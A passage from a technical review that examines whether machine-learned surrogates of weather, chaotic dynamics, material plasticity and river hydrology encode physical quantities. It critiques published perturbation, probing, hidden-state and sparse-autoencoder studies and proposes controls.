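| FourCastNet | 6% | 23% to 35% | 19% to 40% |
| GraphCast | −8.5% | −11% to 15% | −162% to 5% |

In the first three models, correcting the temperature also improved variables that had not been corrected. The networks therefore use temperature to predict wind and pressure. Outside the tropics, the improvements fit the two balances. Diggikar and colleagues go further and interpret the results for Aurora and Prithvi WxC near the equator as confirming Charney's conjecture that temperature history determines the wind at all latitudes.

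That conclusion needs more support, because part of the improvement could come from a network returning to average winds. Suppose the winds in the undisturbed run have the same average and variance as the real winds but are unrelated to them. The mean squared error is then twice the variance of the wind. Predicting the average wind every time halves this, which reduces the root-mean-square error by 1 − 1/√2, or 29%. Prithvi WxC's 31% reduction near the equator is barely above this, although Aurora's 52% is well above it. The 29% is only a rough guide. Returning to the right average reduces the error by more if the undisturbed run has drifted towards the wrong one, and by less if its winds have become too smooth. Inserting temperatures from a different year would help to separate the explanations, since a return to average winds would still reduce the error but the temperatures would not provide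 information about the actual weather.

Prithvi WxC's response to noisy temperatures is another reason for caution. In Charney's experiment, winds near the equator improved appreciably only when the temperature error was below about 0.25 degrees. Diggikar and colleagues added errors of 0.7 to 2 degrees, and Prithvi WxC's wind still improved by at least 26.7% at every latitude tested. The network may have averaged out the noise, which differed at each insertion, or it may rely on broad statistical patterns that small temperature errors hardly affect. Finding out whether it computes the thickness of atmospheric layers along the way would require decoding the network's own layers.

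GraphCast's negative scores are weak evidence that it lacks the coupling. When the researchers inserted correct winds instead, its temperature forecast at 40 degrees north improved by 69%. Its undisturbed run was already becoming much less accurate by day 40, and its public software supports forecasts of only ten days. Inserting temperatures at all 37 levels also made it unstable, with winds of nearly 1,900 metres per second near the South Pole, so the published scores come from an experiment that left out the top 11 levels. Overwriting one field creates a combination of fields absent from the network's training data, and the resulting errors can look like missing physics.

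Each model ran only once per experiment, from a single starting date, so small differences between models may be due to chance. Prithvi WxC's reference data also came from a different reconstruction of past weather. Most importantly, no physics-based model went through the same procedure, so the size of a correct response is unknown.

### Responses with a known answer

A much smaller system makes it possible to calibrate such a test. Lorenz-63 is a three-variable model of convection:

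dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The trajectory of the Lorenz-63 system circles within one of two wings and switches between them at irregular times. In *A Response Theory Probe for Learned Stochastic AI Simulators, Tested on Lorenz-63*, Böger, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the system and asked whether surrogates trained on this motion would respond correctly to a small constant push on the variable x.

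They did not have to push the surrogates, because response theory derives the effect of a small push from the undisturbed motion. Take a single variable that decays at rate λ while noise disturbs it, so that dx/dt = −λx + noise. A constant push ε shifts its long-run average by ε/λ, and we can measure λ by watching how fast the variable's natural fluctuations fade. Lorenz-63 has many such modes, which are functions of the state whose expected values fade at fixed rates, some of them while oscillating. If βⱼ is the contribution of mode j and λⱼ its decay rate, the shift in the average of x per unit of push is

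χ = Σ βⱼ/λⱼ

For oscillating modes, λⱼ is a complex number.

The simplest surrogates were two small networks of the same design, one of which learned the rate of change and the other the next state. A neural ODE also used that design but was trained on multi-step predictions, and a neural SDE added learned noise to it. The reservoir computer was a large random recurrent network in which only the output layer was trained. Böger and colleagues also tried an untuned transformer. As a positive control, they used SINDy, a regression method that builds equations from a library of candidate terms. The library contained the terms of the true equations, so SINDy should pass a sound test.

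Every rollout went through four groups of checks, which the researchers call rungs:

- Long-run statistics: the distribution of x, how quickly x loses its correlation with earlier values, how often the trajectory switches wings, and how it divides its time between them.
- Total response: whether χ lies within the range of 100 true trajectories.
- Slow modes: whether the two slowest non-oscillating modes match the true ones.
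- Oscillating modes: the same comparison for four oscillating modes.

A finite trajectory of the true system can fail these checks by chance. Böger and colleagues therefore scored 50 fresh true trajectories as if they came from a perfect surrogate, to measure each rung's false-alarm rate. For the total response, they instead left out each true trajectory in turn and checked whether it fell within the range of the others. The table gives the percentage of rollouts that failed each rung.

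| Model | Rollouts | Long-run statistics | Total response | Slow modes | Oscillating modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True system | 50 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| SINDy | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Reservoir computer | 78 | 63 | 8 | 76 | 100 |
| Neural ODE | 80 | 93 | 9 | 24 | 86 |
| Neural SDE | 80 | 100 | 9 | 23 | 83 |
| Transformer | 80 | 79 | 13 | 19 | 73 |
| Network predicting the next state | 80 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
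| Network predicting the rate of change | 80 | 100 | 91 | 100 | 100 |

SINDy's failure rates are statistically consistent with those of the true system, although ten rollouts are too few to reveal a small difference. The two simplest networks failed almost every test. The one meant to learn the rate of change learned its average over each training interval instead of the instantaneous rate, and the trajectory ended up on one wing in 33 of its 80 rollouts.

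The reservoir computer's results show why matching long-run statistics is not enough. Of its 26 rollouts that passed both the first rung and the total-response check, 20 failed on the slow modes, compared with only 3 of the 48 true trajectories that passed the same checks. By contrast, the neural ODE switched wings about 5% too often but matched the slow modes in about three quarters of its rollouts. Böger and colleagues suggest that training on several steps at once helps because slow modes hardly change in one step, so errors in them barely affect a one-step loss.

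Some of the high failure rates have other causes. When the researchers ran the true equations with the neural ODE's longer time step, all ten runs failed the first rung. A perfect network would probably have failed too, so the neural ODE's 93% failure rate is weak evidence of what it learned. However, the runs with the true equations switched wings too rarely, whereas the neural ODE switched too often, so the excess switching must come from learning. The failures on oscillating modes are also less serious than they look. Two of these modes have nearly equal frequencies, and the reservoir computer mixed them up every time but recovered the pair as a whole in 97% of rollouts.

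The slow-mode result depends on the pass threshold, which Böger and colleagues originally set from 16 true trajectories. Resetting it from the 50 fresh ones lowered the reservoir computer's failure rate from 76% to 55% and the neural ODE's from 24% to 7%, so the reservoir computer's rate remained higher. Of the 26 reservoir rollouts that had passed the earlier checks, 14 still failed, compared with 1 of the 48 true trajectories.

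The total response, χ, did not reveal the reservoir computer's error because χ depends mostly on fast motion. In the true system, a median of 89% of χ built up within one time unit, whereas the slow modes take two to three time units to fade to about a third of their size. The response to a push that favours one wing over the other might depend much more on the slow modes, so a surrogate that responds correctly to one kind of push may respond wrongly to another.

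## Comparing hidden states with physical internal variables

A recurrent surrogate carries information from one step to the next in its hidden state. Output tests can show that the surrogate responds wrongly to a push, but not what this state contains. We can record the hidden state at every step and compare it with the quantities that carry the physical system's history.

### What the memory has to contain

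Suppose a bar has a stiffness E of 1, yields at a stress of 0.6 and does not harden. If we stretch it straight to a strain of 0.5, its stress is 0.5. If we first stretch it to a strain of 1.0, the stress stops rising at 0.6 and the other 0.4 of the strain becomes permanent. Returning to a strain of 0.5 then leaves a stress of only 0.1. No function of the current strain alone can give both stresses, so the formula σ = E(ε − εᵖ) subtracts the plastic strain εᵖ, which is 0 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, from the current strain ε.

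Given εᵖ and the strains still to come, we can compute every later stress without knowing how the bar reached its present state. A recurrent network needs something equivalent in its hidden state. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common recurrent design, each memory cell follows the rule

new value = g × old value + new information

where the network computes g, a number between 0 and 1, at every step. With g = 1 a cell can hold a plastic strain indefinitely, and with a smaller g its contents fade, like the stress in a viscoelastic polymer held at constant strain. An accurate network must therefore carry enough to tell apart histories that lead to different stresses, but it can arrange this information in many ways.

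### The first comparisons

Koeppe, Selzer and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Mechanics*, trained an LSTM with 52 memory cells on the bar described above. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combinations of cells that vary most. On a randomly chosen test path, a leading component followed the plastic strain with the opposite sign. They concluded that such a match shows the network has understood the mechanics.

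The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network was also trained to output the plastic strain. Its last layer is linear, so if the network is accurate, plastic strain must be a weighted sum of that layer's inputs. Even without this second output, plastic strain could be computed from any hidden state that contains the current strain and the correct stress, since εᵖ = ε − σ/E.

The accumulated plastic strain p, which never decreases, would be a harder target. If we compress the stretched bar to a strain of −0.6, the plastic strain returns from 0.4 to 0 while p rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Unlike this bar's stress, copper's depends on p. But p can be inferred from the current stress only while the copper is yielding, so a network has to store p the rest of the time.

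In *NeuralHydrology* (2019), Kratzert and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict river flow from weather data and found memory cells that behaved like stores of water.

### Did three networks rediscover their material laws?

In *Neural Networks as Physics-Consistent Surrogates*, Pati and Mallikarjunaiah (2025) make the more ambitious claim that their networks learned the underlying mechanisms and did not merely fit curves. They trained a separate network for each of three materials: a rubber-like solid, a metal and a viscoelastic material. The training data were noise-free and came from known formulas. All three networks predicted stress very accurately, and the claim about mechanisms is based on further analysis.

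The rubber-like solid follows the Mooney–Rivlin law, which they write as

σ = 2(C₁ + C₂/λ)(λ − 1/λ²)

where λ is the current length divided by the original length and C₁ and C₂ are material constants. They fitted this formula to the network's predictions, obtained C₁ = 0.329 and C₂ = 0.092, and described the network as having implicitly rediscovered the law. But the fit uses only the network's outputs, so it can't tell us how the network computes its answer.

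The fitted constants are also hard to reconcile with the data. Pati and Mallikarjunaiah drew both constants from the range 0.2 to 1.0, but the fitted C₂ is below 0.1. Normalisation might explain this, because they rescaled every variable to lie between 0 and 1. For example, dividing all stresses by 2.43 would turn true constants of 0.80 and 0.224 into the fitted values. The fitted curve reaches 0.94 at λ = 1.6, close to the maximum of 1 that such a rescaling would produce.

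This explanation works only if the rescaling left λ unchanged and kept zero stress at zero. The formula always gives zero stress at λ = 1, but the data include compression, so mapping the lowest stress to 0 would have moved the zero point. We can't use the true constants to check the explanation, because the paper reports a close match to them without giving their values. The paper also fits a simpler law, σ = μ(λ² − 1/λ), with μ = 0.333. At λ = 1.6, this law gives a stress of 0.64 and the other fit gives 0.94, so they can't both describe the same curve well.

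The random constants pose a more basic difficulty. The network receives only the stretch λ, so it can predict only one stress at each stretch. It could not have matched several materials with different constants, so its tiny test error suggests that the data came from a single material.

The next piece of evidence is the network's sensitivity to its input. The tangent modulus, dσ/dλ, is the slope of the stress curve and measures the stiffness of the material at that stretch. Pati and Mallikarjunaiah computed two attributions:

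Gradient × Input = λ·dσ/dλ

Integrated Gradients = the slope added up from 1 to λ = σ(λ) − σ(1)

With one input, Integrated Gradients returns the predicted stress because σ(1) is zero, so it follows the stress curve whatever happens inside the network. The attributions also correlated with the tangent modulus at 0.97, but a smooth curve that fits the stress closely usually has about the right slope.

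The reported correlation of 0.96 between the two attributions is harder to explain. For the printed law, with any constants in the stated range, λ·dσ/dλ decreases as λ goes from 1 to 1.6, while the stress increases. An exact surrogate would therefore give a negative correlation. The correlation could be positive if the derivative was multiplied by a rescaled stretch that starts near zero instead of by λ, or if the code used a different version of the law from the printed one. In either case, the agreement depends on a choice made outside the network.

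### Memory supplied as an input

The metal is more relevant to memory because its stress depends on the loading history. Pati and Mallikarjunaiah used a Chaboche model, in which plastic deformation shifts the range of stresses that the metal can bear without yielding. The size of this shift is an internal variable called the backstress. Using SHAP, an attribution method, they found that plastic strain received 68% of the total attribution and strain received 32%. They took this as evidence that the network had internalised the metal's memory.

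However, SHAP could give plastic strain a share only if plastic strain was an input. Another chart labels the input as the plastic strain from the previous step, although the paper's formula for the network lists only the strain and the hidden state. Having plastic strain as an input undermines the claim about memory, because a network without any hidden state could then compute the next stress. In the printed equations, the backstress is a constant multiple of the plastic strain, so for a given material and step length, the previous plastic strain and the new strain determine the next stress.

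The 68% share also does not show that plastic strain governs the stress. The two strains have equal and opposite weights in σ = E(ε − εᵖ), and their shares depend partly on how much each one varies in the data.

A plot of the hidden state's two leading principal components also traced closed loops when the load repeated, which Pati and Mallikarjunaiah interpret as stored history. But plastic strain lags behind total strain when the load reverses, so the inputs form a loop themselves, and even a network without memory would map it to another loop. A fairer experiment would remove plastic strain from the inputs and compare the hidden state with the backstress on loading paths that reach the same strain by different routes.

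The viscoelastic surrogate received only strain, so it did need a memory. It had three layers of gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are simpler than LSTM units. Pati and Mallikarjunaiah use the measurements in the table to match each successive layer to a slower process.

| Layer | Proposed role | Variance in first component, text | Variance in first component, summary table | Mean wavelet power | Spectral slope |
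|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immediate elastic response | 99.8% | 76% | 0.25 | −11.93 |
| 2 | Intermediate relaxation | 81.1% | 41% | 0.68 | −12.09 |
| 3 | Long-term memory | 81.9% | 63% | 1.67 | −11.89 |

They interpret a steeper spectral slope as faster loss of memory. The slopes differ by less than 2%, and the second layer has the steepest slope, not the first. Wavelet power measures how strongly the activations fluctuate, so it rises if a layer's numbers are simply larger. The two sets of variance figures disagree, and neither measures time. A more direct test would apply a sudden strain, hold it, and measure how long each layer's activations take to settle.

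### Why a correct memory can look wrong

A network can also have exactly the right memory and fail a simple comparison. Suppose the stress in a viscoelastic material is the sum of two parts, z₁ and z₂, which fade at different rates after each strain increment Δε:

new z₁ = 0.9z₁ + Δε

new z₂ = 0.5z₂ + Δε

σ = z₁ + z₂

A network might carry the sum s = z₁ + z₂ and the difference d = z₁ − z₂ instead. Substituting these into the equations gives

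new s = 0.7s + 0.2d + 2Δε

new d = 0.2s + 0.7d

σ = s

The two descriptions give the same stress for every possible loading, so stress data cannot distinguish them. The same is true of any linear model with new z = Az + BΔε and σ = c·z. If M is an invertible matrix, the mixed variables y = Mz follow new y = MAM⁻¹y + MBΔε, with σ = cM⁻¹y, and give the same stresses.

Searching for a single hidden unit that matches a physical variable can miss a variable that the hidden state contains. Suppose two units hold s = z₁ + z₂ and d = z₁ − z₂, where the physical variables z₁ and z₂ vary independently and by equal amounts. Each unit has a correlation of only 1/√2, or about 0.71, with z₁, although z₁ can be recovered exactly as (s + d)/2. A unit that mixes six such variables equally has a correlation of 0.41 with each.

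A linear probe can undo the mixing because it uses the whole hidden state, but PCA can't be relied on to do so. In the two-variable case, s and d are also uncorrelated and have equal variances, so PCA can't single out z₁ and z₂. If the variances differ, PCA finds the directions in which the hidden state varies most, but these depend on the scale the network gives each number, which has no physical meaning.

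An ordinary recurrent network has even more freedom, because it can transform its variables nonlinearly as well as mix them. For example, it could store the cube of a plastic strain and take the cube root when computing the stress. A linear probe might then recover the strain poorly, even though the hidden state encodes it exactly.

### When separate trainings agree

Physical structure in the model can rule out these distortions. Raj and colleagues use one learned function to compute the stored energy from the strain and the internal variables, and another to compute the dissipation, which governs how fast those variables change. The dissipation function is allowed to depend only on the variables' rates.

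Suppose the dissipation for one variable ξ is half the square of its rate. If we replace ξ with η = 2ξ, the dissipation becomes one eighth of the square of η's rate, which still depends only on a rate. If we replace it with η = e^ξ − 1, it becomes

½ (rate of η)² / (1 + η)²

This depends on η itself, so the model doesn't allow it. Raj and colleagues prove in general that if two such models give the same stress for every loading, and a smooth invertible map connects their internal variables, the map must be linear.

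The proof requires that loading be able to bring the variables to any combination of values and rates within some region. This can fail when there are more internal variables than independent strain components, so the theorem may not cover tests that only stretch a sample in one direction. The theorem also assumes a strictly convex dissipation function, which excludes materials whose stress does not depend on loading speed, such as the simple bar above.

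Raj and colleagues tested the idea on simulated magnesium made of 128 crystal grains. Each grain can deform through 12 slip systems and 6 twinning systems, giving 2,304 mechanisms across the material. They trained models with different numbers of internal variables and found no significant improvement beyond six. The relative error in stress was about 2%. Six is also the number of independent strain components, so the model meets the theorem's condition on the number of variables.

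They then trained the same design twice from different random starting weights. The two sets of internal variables looked different when plotted against time, but a linear map fitted on the training paths predicted one set from the other on test paths with a median error of about 3%. The two runs therefore learned nearly the same internal variables, apart from linear mixing.

Reproducible variables are not necessarily physical, and these two models shared their data and architecture. Six variables can't represent 2,304 mechanisms separately, but they might represent averages over families of slip systems. Regressing such averages from the simulation on the six variables would test this, but the experiment compared the models only with each other. *On architectural choices for interpretability and thermodynamic consistency* (Maia, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reviews a comparison with known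 variables, in which Flaschel and colleagues learned a model with a similar energy structure and a linear map recovered the internal variables of the reference material law.

### Networks with a real material law inside

An engineer can also build a surrogate that doesn't have to learn the memory. Maia and colleagues do this with physically recurrent neural networks, which contain the actual material law. Their example is a composite of elastic fibres in a plastic matrix. A detailed simulation of a small block gives the local stresses and their average, and the surrogate has to predict the average stress from the overall strain.

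The first layer of the network turns the overall strain into local strains at 2 to 30 imaginary points. At each point, the ordinary plasticity law computes the stress and updates the plastic strain. The last layer combines the local stresses into the average stress. The network's memory consists of plastic strains by definition, but because the points are imaginary, these strains need not match those in the real matrix.

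Whether the hidden states match physical internal variables depends largely on the network's last layer. In the most flexible design, any local stress component can contribute to any component of the average, whereas averaging a real stress field never mixes components. In one trained network, the largest weight for the average horizontal stress was on a vertical stress at one of the points.

The scale of the local values is also partly arbitrary. While the material is elastic, doubling every local strain and halving every output weight leaves the prediction unchanged. Maia and colleagues limited this freedom by making the weights for each output component add up to one, as in a weighted average. The table shows results for designs normalised this way, after training on up to five loading paths.

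| Last layer | Error in average stress | Mean stress compared with real matrix | Maximum stress compared with real matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixes all stress components | Below 5% | Poor match | Poor match |
| Keeps components separate | Below 5% | Error as low as 10% | Error below 20% at best |
| One weight for each point | About 12% | Error as low as 10% | Poor match |
| Tied to the first layer to balance energy | Below 5% | Poor match | Poor match |

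The energy-balancing design guarantees that the work done on the composite equals the weighted sum of the work done at the points, and that the material never returns more energy than it received. It also needed the least data, with an error below 10% after training on a single path. Yet its internal stresses did not resemble those in the matrix. A surrogate can therefore be accurate, obey thermodynamics and contain the correct local law without its internal values matching the physical ones.

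In all the normalised designs, plastic strains matched the real matrix less well than stresses did. Maia and colleagues consider this unsurprising, since they trained the networks only on average stress. The material probably adds to the problem because its hardening levels off. At large deformations, quite different plastic strains produce almost the same stress, so the training data hardly distinguish them.

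The better-matched design still has a practical use. Engineers want to know the largest hydrostatic stress (the part of the stress that acts equally in all directions) in the matrix because it helps to predict failure. The largest value among the imaginary points had an average error of about 24% after training on four or five paths, although the network had never trained on this quantity. Training on both targets reduced the errors to between 7% and 10%, but a match with the maximum then no longer shows that the network found it unaided.

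### The same loading path in smaller steps

We can test two properties of real internal variables without knowing their values. In a material whose response does not depend on loading speed, holding the strain constant changes nothing, which Maia and colleagues call stationarity. Dividing the same loading path into more steps should also leave the stresses unchanged, apart from numerical error. They call this self-consistency.

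A recurrent network can easily violate both, because it updates its hidden state at every step even if the strain has hardly changed. A memory cell that loses 1% of its contents per step keeps 61% after 50 steps but only 0.004% after 1,000. The network may have learned to compensate for the loss over 50 steps, but the compensation will be wrong when the same path is divided into 1,000 steps.

Arora, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Constitutive Behavior of Materials via Neural Operators and Causal Attention*, measured this effect in a simulated metal with hardening. They trained each surrogate on 9,000 smooth, random loading paths of 50 steps, then tested it on 100 zigzag paths divided into different numbers of steps. The table gives the average relative error in stress.

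| Surrogate | 50 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Network that sees the last ten steps | 1.20% | 9.87% |
| GRU | 0.32% | 12.41% |
| Fourier neural operator | 4.28% | 7.49% |
| Fourier neural operator with attention | 0.75% | 2.01% |

The GRU was the most accurate at the resolution it was trained on, but its error grew almost fortyfold when the resolution changed. Its hidden state could correlate very well with plastic strain at 50 steps and still not behave like plastic strain. Maia and colleagues describe such a case in earlier work by Bonatti and Mohr, who designed a recurrent network with few state variables. These variables correlated well with the reference material's internal variables, but the network satisfied neither stationarity nor self-consistency. We should therefore repeat any comparison of hidden states at several step sizes. For viscoelastic materials, the test must keep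 the timing of the load unchanged, because their stress relaxes even at constant strain.

The most robust surrogate in the table has no hidden state. It takes the whole strain path and returns the whole stress path at once. Its attention mechanism, which weighs information from different times, can use only past and present strains. But the Fourier layer that follows mixes all times together, so the architecture allows a later strain to affect an earlier stress, which can't happen in a real material.

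Arora and colleagues cut one path off at ten different times and ran the network on each shortened version. The error stayed between 0.33% and 1.06%, so any influence of later inputs on earlier stresses was small for that path. Changing only the later part of many paths and checking whether the earlier stresses change would test this more thoroughly. The design also has no compact memory to compare with plastic strain, so an engineer who chooses it gains self-consistency but loses that check.

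### Stores of water in a river basin

River flow depends on the past in much the same way. A storm on dry soil may barely raise a river, while the same storm on wet soil causes a flood, and snow that falls in January may not reach the river until May. Hydrologists describe this memory with stores of water that follow a simple balance:

new store = old store + precipitation − evaporation − flow to the river

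The LSTM's update rule closely resembles a water balance, but an ordinary memory cell has no units and can gain or lose content freely. Hoedt and colleagues changed the rule in 2021 so that water entering a cell must stay there, move to another cell or leave the network. Each cell's content then represents an amount of water.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling*, extended this design to a grid covering 3,688 square kilometres of mountains in Colorado. Each grid cell has a fast store and a slow one. Water can flow towards the river or leave through a separate outlet that stands for evaporation and other losses. The network receives daily precipitation and temperature, and its only training target is the flow measured at river gauges. One version takes in no water except precipitation, and a relaxed version can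 also add or remove water to account for sources and losses missing from the data.

The flow predictions were competitive with those of other neural networks and a physics-based model. Wang and colleagues also found that the rise and fall of the stores' contents resembled that of soil moisture, which was not used in training. But their soil-moisture reference comes from a land-surface model that NASA corrects with satellite observations, so some of the agreement could be with that model's assumptions about how soil wets and dries.

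The network removed winter snow water from its stores too early instead of keeping it for the spring. In this basin, much of the year's precipitation falls as snow and feeds the river when it melts, with the highest flow usually in May and June. The network could still predict the flow well because a river gauge records only the water that passes it. A model can lose too much water in winter and make up for it by losing too little later in the year. The relaxed version can also make up a shortfall by adding water.

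Built-in conservation did not prevent this error, since water that leaves through the wrong outlet still counts in the water balance. It did make the error easier to find, because the stores hold amounts of water that Wang and colleagues could compare with independent estimates of the snow on the ground.

### What a seasonal correlation can show

Soil moisture, snow, temperature and river flow all vary with the seasons, so two of them can correlate strongly even if nothing else connects them. Suppose the same seasonal pattern accounts for 80% of the variation in soil moisture and 80% of the variation in a network's hidden state, and the remaining variation in each is unrelated. Their correlation is then 0.8, although the hidden state is no help in working out whether this June is wetter than usual. Correlation can also stay high when the timing is wrong. Two yearly sine waves one month apart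 have a correlation of 0.87, but a one-month delay in snowmelt would ruin a flood forecast.

Subtracting the average for each calendar date from both series removes the seasonal cycle they share. If a store still follows soil moisture in an unusually dry spring, the season cannot explain the match, but recent rain could, because it raises both. A useful baseline is therefore a simple leaking store that receives the same rain and loses, say, 5% of its contents each day. If the network's store matches soil moisture no better than this baseline, the match shows only that the network retains information about recent rain. That might be enough to predict flow, since recent rain explains much of soil moisture, but it is a weaker finding than that the network has learned a model of the soil.

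Comparing places also helps, because two neighbouring valleys share seasons and often storms but differ in soil and snow cover. A learned store that reproduces the difference between the valleys is more informative than one that reproduces their average.

Warming the input tests more directly whether a hidden state tracks snow or only the time of year. If we raise every temperature by three degrees and leave precipitation unchanged, more of the winter precipitation should fall as rain and the snow should melt earlier. The snow store should be smaller in spring and the river should peak sooner. We know the direction of these changes better than their size, so we should run the same test on a physics-based model. We should also check both the store and the flow, because a network like the one in Colorado could shift its spring peak in the right direction even after its store has lost the snow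 that should have caused the peak.

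## Searching activations for physical quantities

A surrogate for copper has to store only a few physical variables, so we know what to look for in its hidden state. Larger networks are harder to search. For example, GraphCast computes 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points around the globe, in each of sixteen layers, and it could encode a physical quantity across many of them. A probe tests for a quantity we name in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead splits the activations into thousands of features, and we check whether any of them track a physical quantity.

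### Fitting and scoring a linear probe

Suppose we want to know whether a fluid surrogate encodes enstrophy, the integral of squared vorticity over the flow. Vorticity measures how fast the fluid spins at each point. We run the network on many flows, record the activations h of one layer, and compute the enstrophy q of each flow from its velocities. We then choose weights w and an offset b that minimise the sum of (q − w·h − b)², usually with a small penalty on large weights. The score comes from flows that played no part in the fitting:

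R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the probe) / (variance of q)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The test flows should come from separate simulations, because neighbouring time steps are nearly identical and a random split would put near-copies of the test flows in the fitting data.

A low probe score doesn't show that the quantity is missing from the activations. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) derives a limit on a linear probe's error when it estimates the change in a physical quantity from one step to the next. The limit grows with the network's own prediction error and with the curvature of the physical law, so a linear probe can fail on a strongly nonlinear law even if the network predicts well.

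A high score can also mislead, and three controls help to interpret it.

**Shuffled targets.** A probe can memorise its answers. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this with probes that read a word's part of speech from a language network. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which a probe could learn only by memorising. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on the real task is much weaker evidence about what the network encodes.

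As a control, we can give each simulation run the enstrophy history of another run. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole label sequences in this way, and its control probes did no better than guessing from position in the sequence. In a physical simulation, such guesses can be very accurate. If enstrophy falls in every run, a probe that reads only the time will score well even with swapped histories.

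Enstrophy may be readable from an untrained network's activations, because it is a function of the input and layers with random weights still pass on much of their input. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) compared an untrained network with trained ones. For every quantity in the table except viscosity, the scores exclude what the time and the type of starting state already predict.

| Quantity | Untrained | Trained to predict a compressed version of the later flow | Trained to predict the flow field itself |
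|---|---|---|---|
| Enstrophy | 0.727 | 0.930 | 0.890 |
| Palinstrophy (integral of the squared gradient of vorticity) | 0.437 | 0.746 | 0.733 |
| Number of vortices | 0.531 | 0.752 | 0.521 |
| Viscosity | 0.481 | 0.457 | 0.710 |

An R² of 0.930 looks much less impressive next to 0.727. Training the network to predict the flow field made viscosity easier to read from its activations, but not the number of vortices.

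**Held-out regimes.** A probe for copper's plastic strain can rely on the total-strain shortcut described earlier, so we should also test the probe on reversed loads. For fluids, we can fit a probe at one viscosity and test it at another. *Striding Across Reynolds Numbers* (2026) uses this kind of split to test forecasts, because a less viscous fluid keeps more of its fine structure.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

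A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, and a layer may represent more features than it has units. For example, two units can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only one feature is active at a time, the direction of the activations shows which one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to find such directions without labels for the features.

Its encoder turns the activations v into a score for each of several thousand features. In a common version, it keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by the direction of its feature and adds up the results:

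α = TopK(W_enc(v − b))

v̂ = W_dec α + b

Training adjusts both matrices and the offset b to make the reconstruction v̂ as close as possible to v. Other versions replace the fixed k with a penalty on the sum of the scores. Training uses no physical quantities, so the researcher has to look for features that match them afterwards. Among thousands of features, the best match may look good by chance.

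An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, which used the TopK rule above, recovered 43%. On a real language model, SAEs with some of their weights frozen at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

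The trained network should also be compared with a randomly initialized one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs often received similar interpretability scores whether or not the language model had been trained. *SAEBench* (2025), however, found that the trained model scored clearly better on most measures that use labelled concepts. This is encouraging for physics, where simulations can supply the labels.

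### Matches with known theory

An early positive result came from nuclear physics. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained networks to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons Z and neutrons N. One property was the binding energy, which holds the nucleus together. With A = N + Z, a standard formula approximates it as

E = a_V·A − a_S·A^(2/3) − a_C·(Z² − Z)/A^(1/3) − a_A·(N − Z)²/A + δ

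where δ depends on whether Z and N are even or odd. The researchers applied PCA to the last hidden layer and compared each component with each term of the formula across all nuclei. One component closely resembled the first term and another resembled δ. A third had a staircase pattern that the formula lacks but that nuclear shell theory predicts.

The match with the first term was almost inevitable, because binding energy grows roughly in proportion to A and the network's output is a weighted sum of this layer's activations. The other two matches are more informative, since the network could have spread those patterns over many components. However, Kitouni and colleagues selected the most similar pairs and judged them partly by eye, without comparing them to a shuffled baseline.

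The network's internal codes for successive values of Z and N also formed a spiral. PCA can produce waves from any smooth sequence, so a spiral alone is weak evidence that the network learned physics. But a network trained on values from nuclear theory formed a similar spiral, and the spiral appeared only when binding energy was among the training targets. This suggests that the shape is related to binding energy and is not just a by-product of the numbers' order.

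Later studies have searched larger networks and reported more matches. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on a middle layer of GraphCast. The best feature for detecting tropical cyclones had an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single unit. Only about one point in 10,000 lay in a cyclone, and a perfect F1 score of 1 would require finding every such point without a false alarm. The date cannot explain this match, because it doesn't give a storm's position. However, a feature that responds to any strong rotation might score as well.

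Two other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is neither an input nor an output of GraphCast. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice from the weather, but they describe their evidence as only a correlation. Ice extent follows the seasons and GraphCast receives the time of year as an input, so these features may only follow the time of year. An SAE trained on activations from an untrained GraphCast also had features with daily and yearly cycles. Some features of the trained model followed only the layout of its internal mesh.

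*Mechanistic Interpretability and Causal Feature Steering of Neural Quantum States* (2026) likewise reports SAE features that correlate strongly with physical observables, in networks that represent quantum states. But a strong correlation can be misleading when the target is close to one of the network's inputs. In *PhysSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) trained SAEs on physics-informed neural networks for six equations. The highest correlation, 0.951, came from a network whose solution was wrong by 95%. Its equation describes a pattern moving at speed 30, so the true solution depends only on x − 30t, and one SAE feature correlated with this quantity. Patil and colleagues conclude that the network had learned the equation's invariant despite failing to solve the equation.

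A simpler explanation is that the feature follows time, one of the network's two inputs. If x runs from −1 to 1 and t from 0 to 1, 30t varies fifteen times as much as x, so x − 30t has a correlation of −0.998 with time alone. The study's control, which shuffled the values of x − 30t among the grid points, cannot distinguish the two explanations.

### Enstrophy in Walrus

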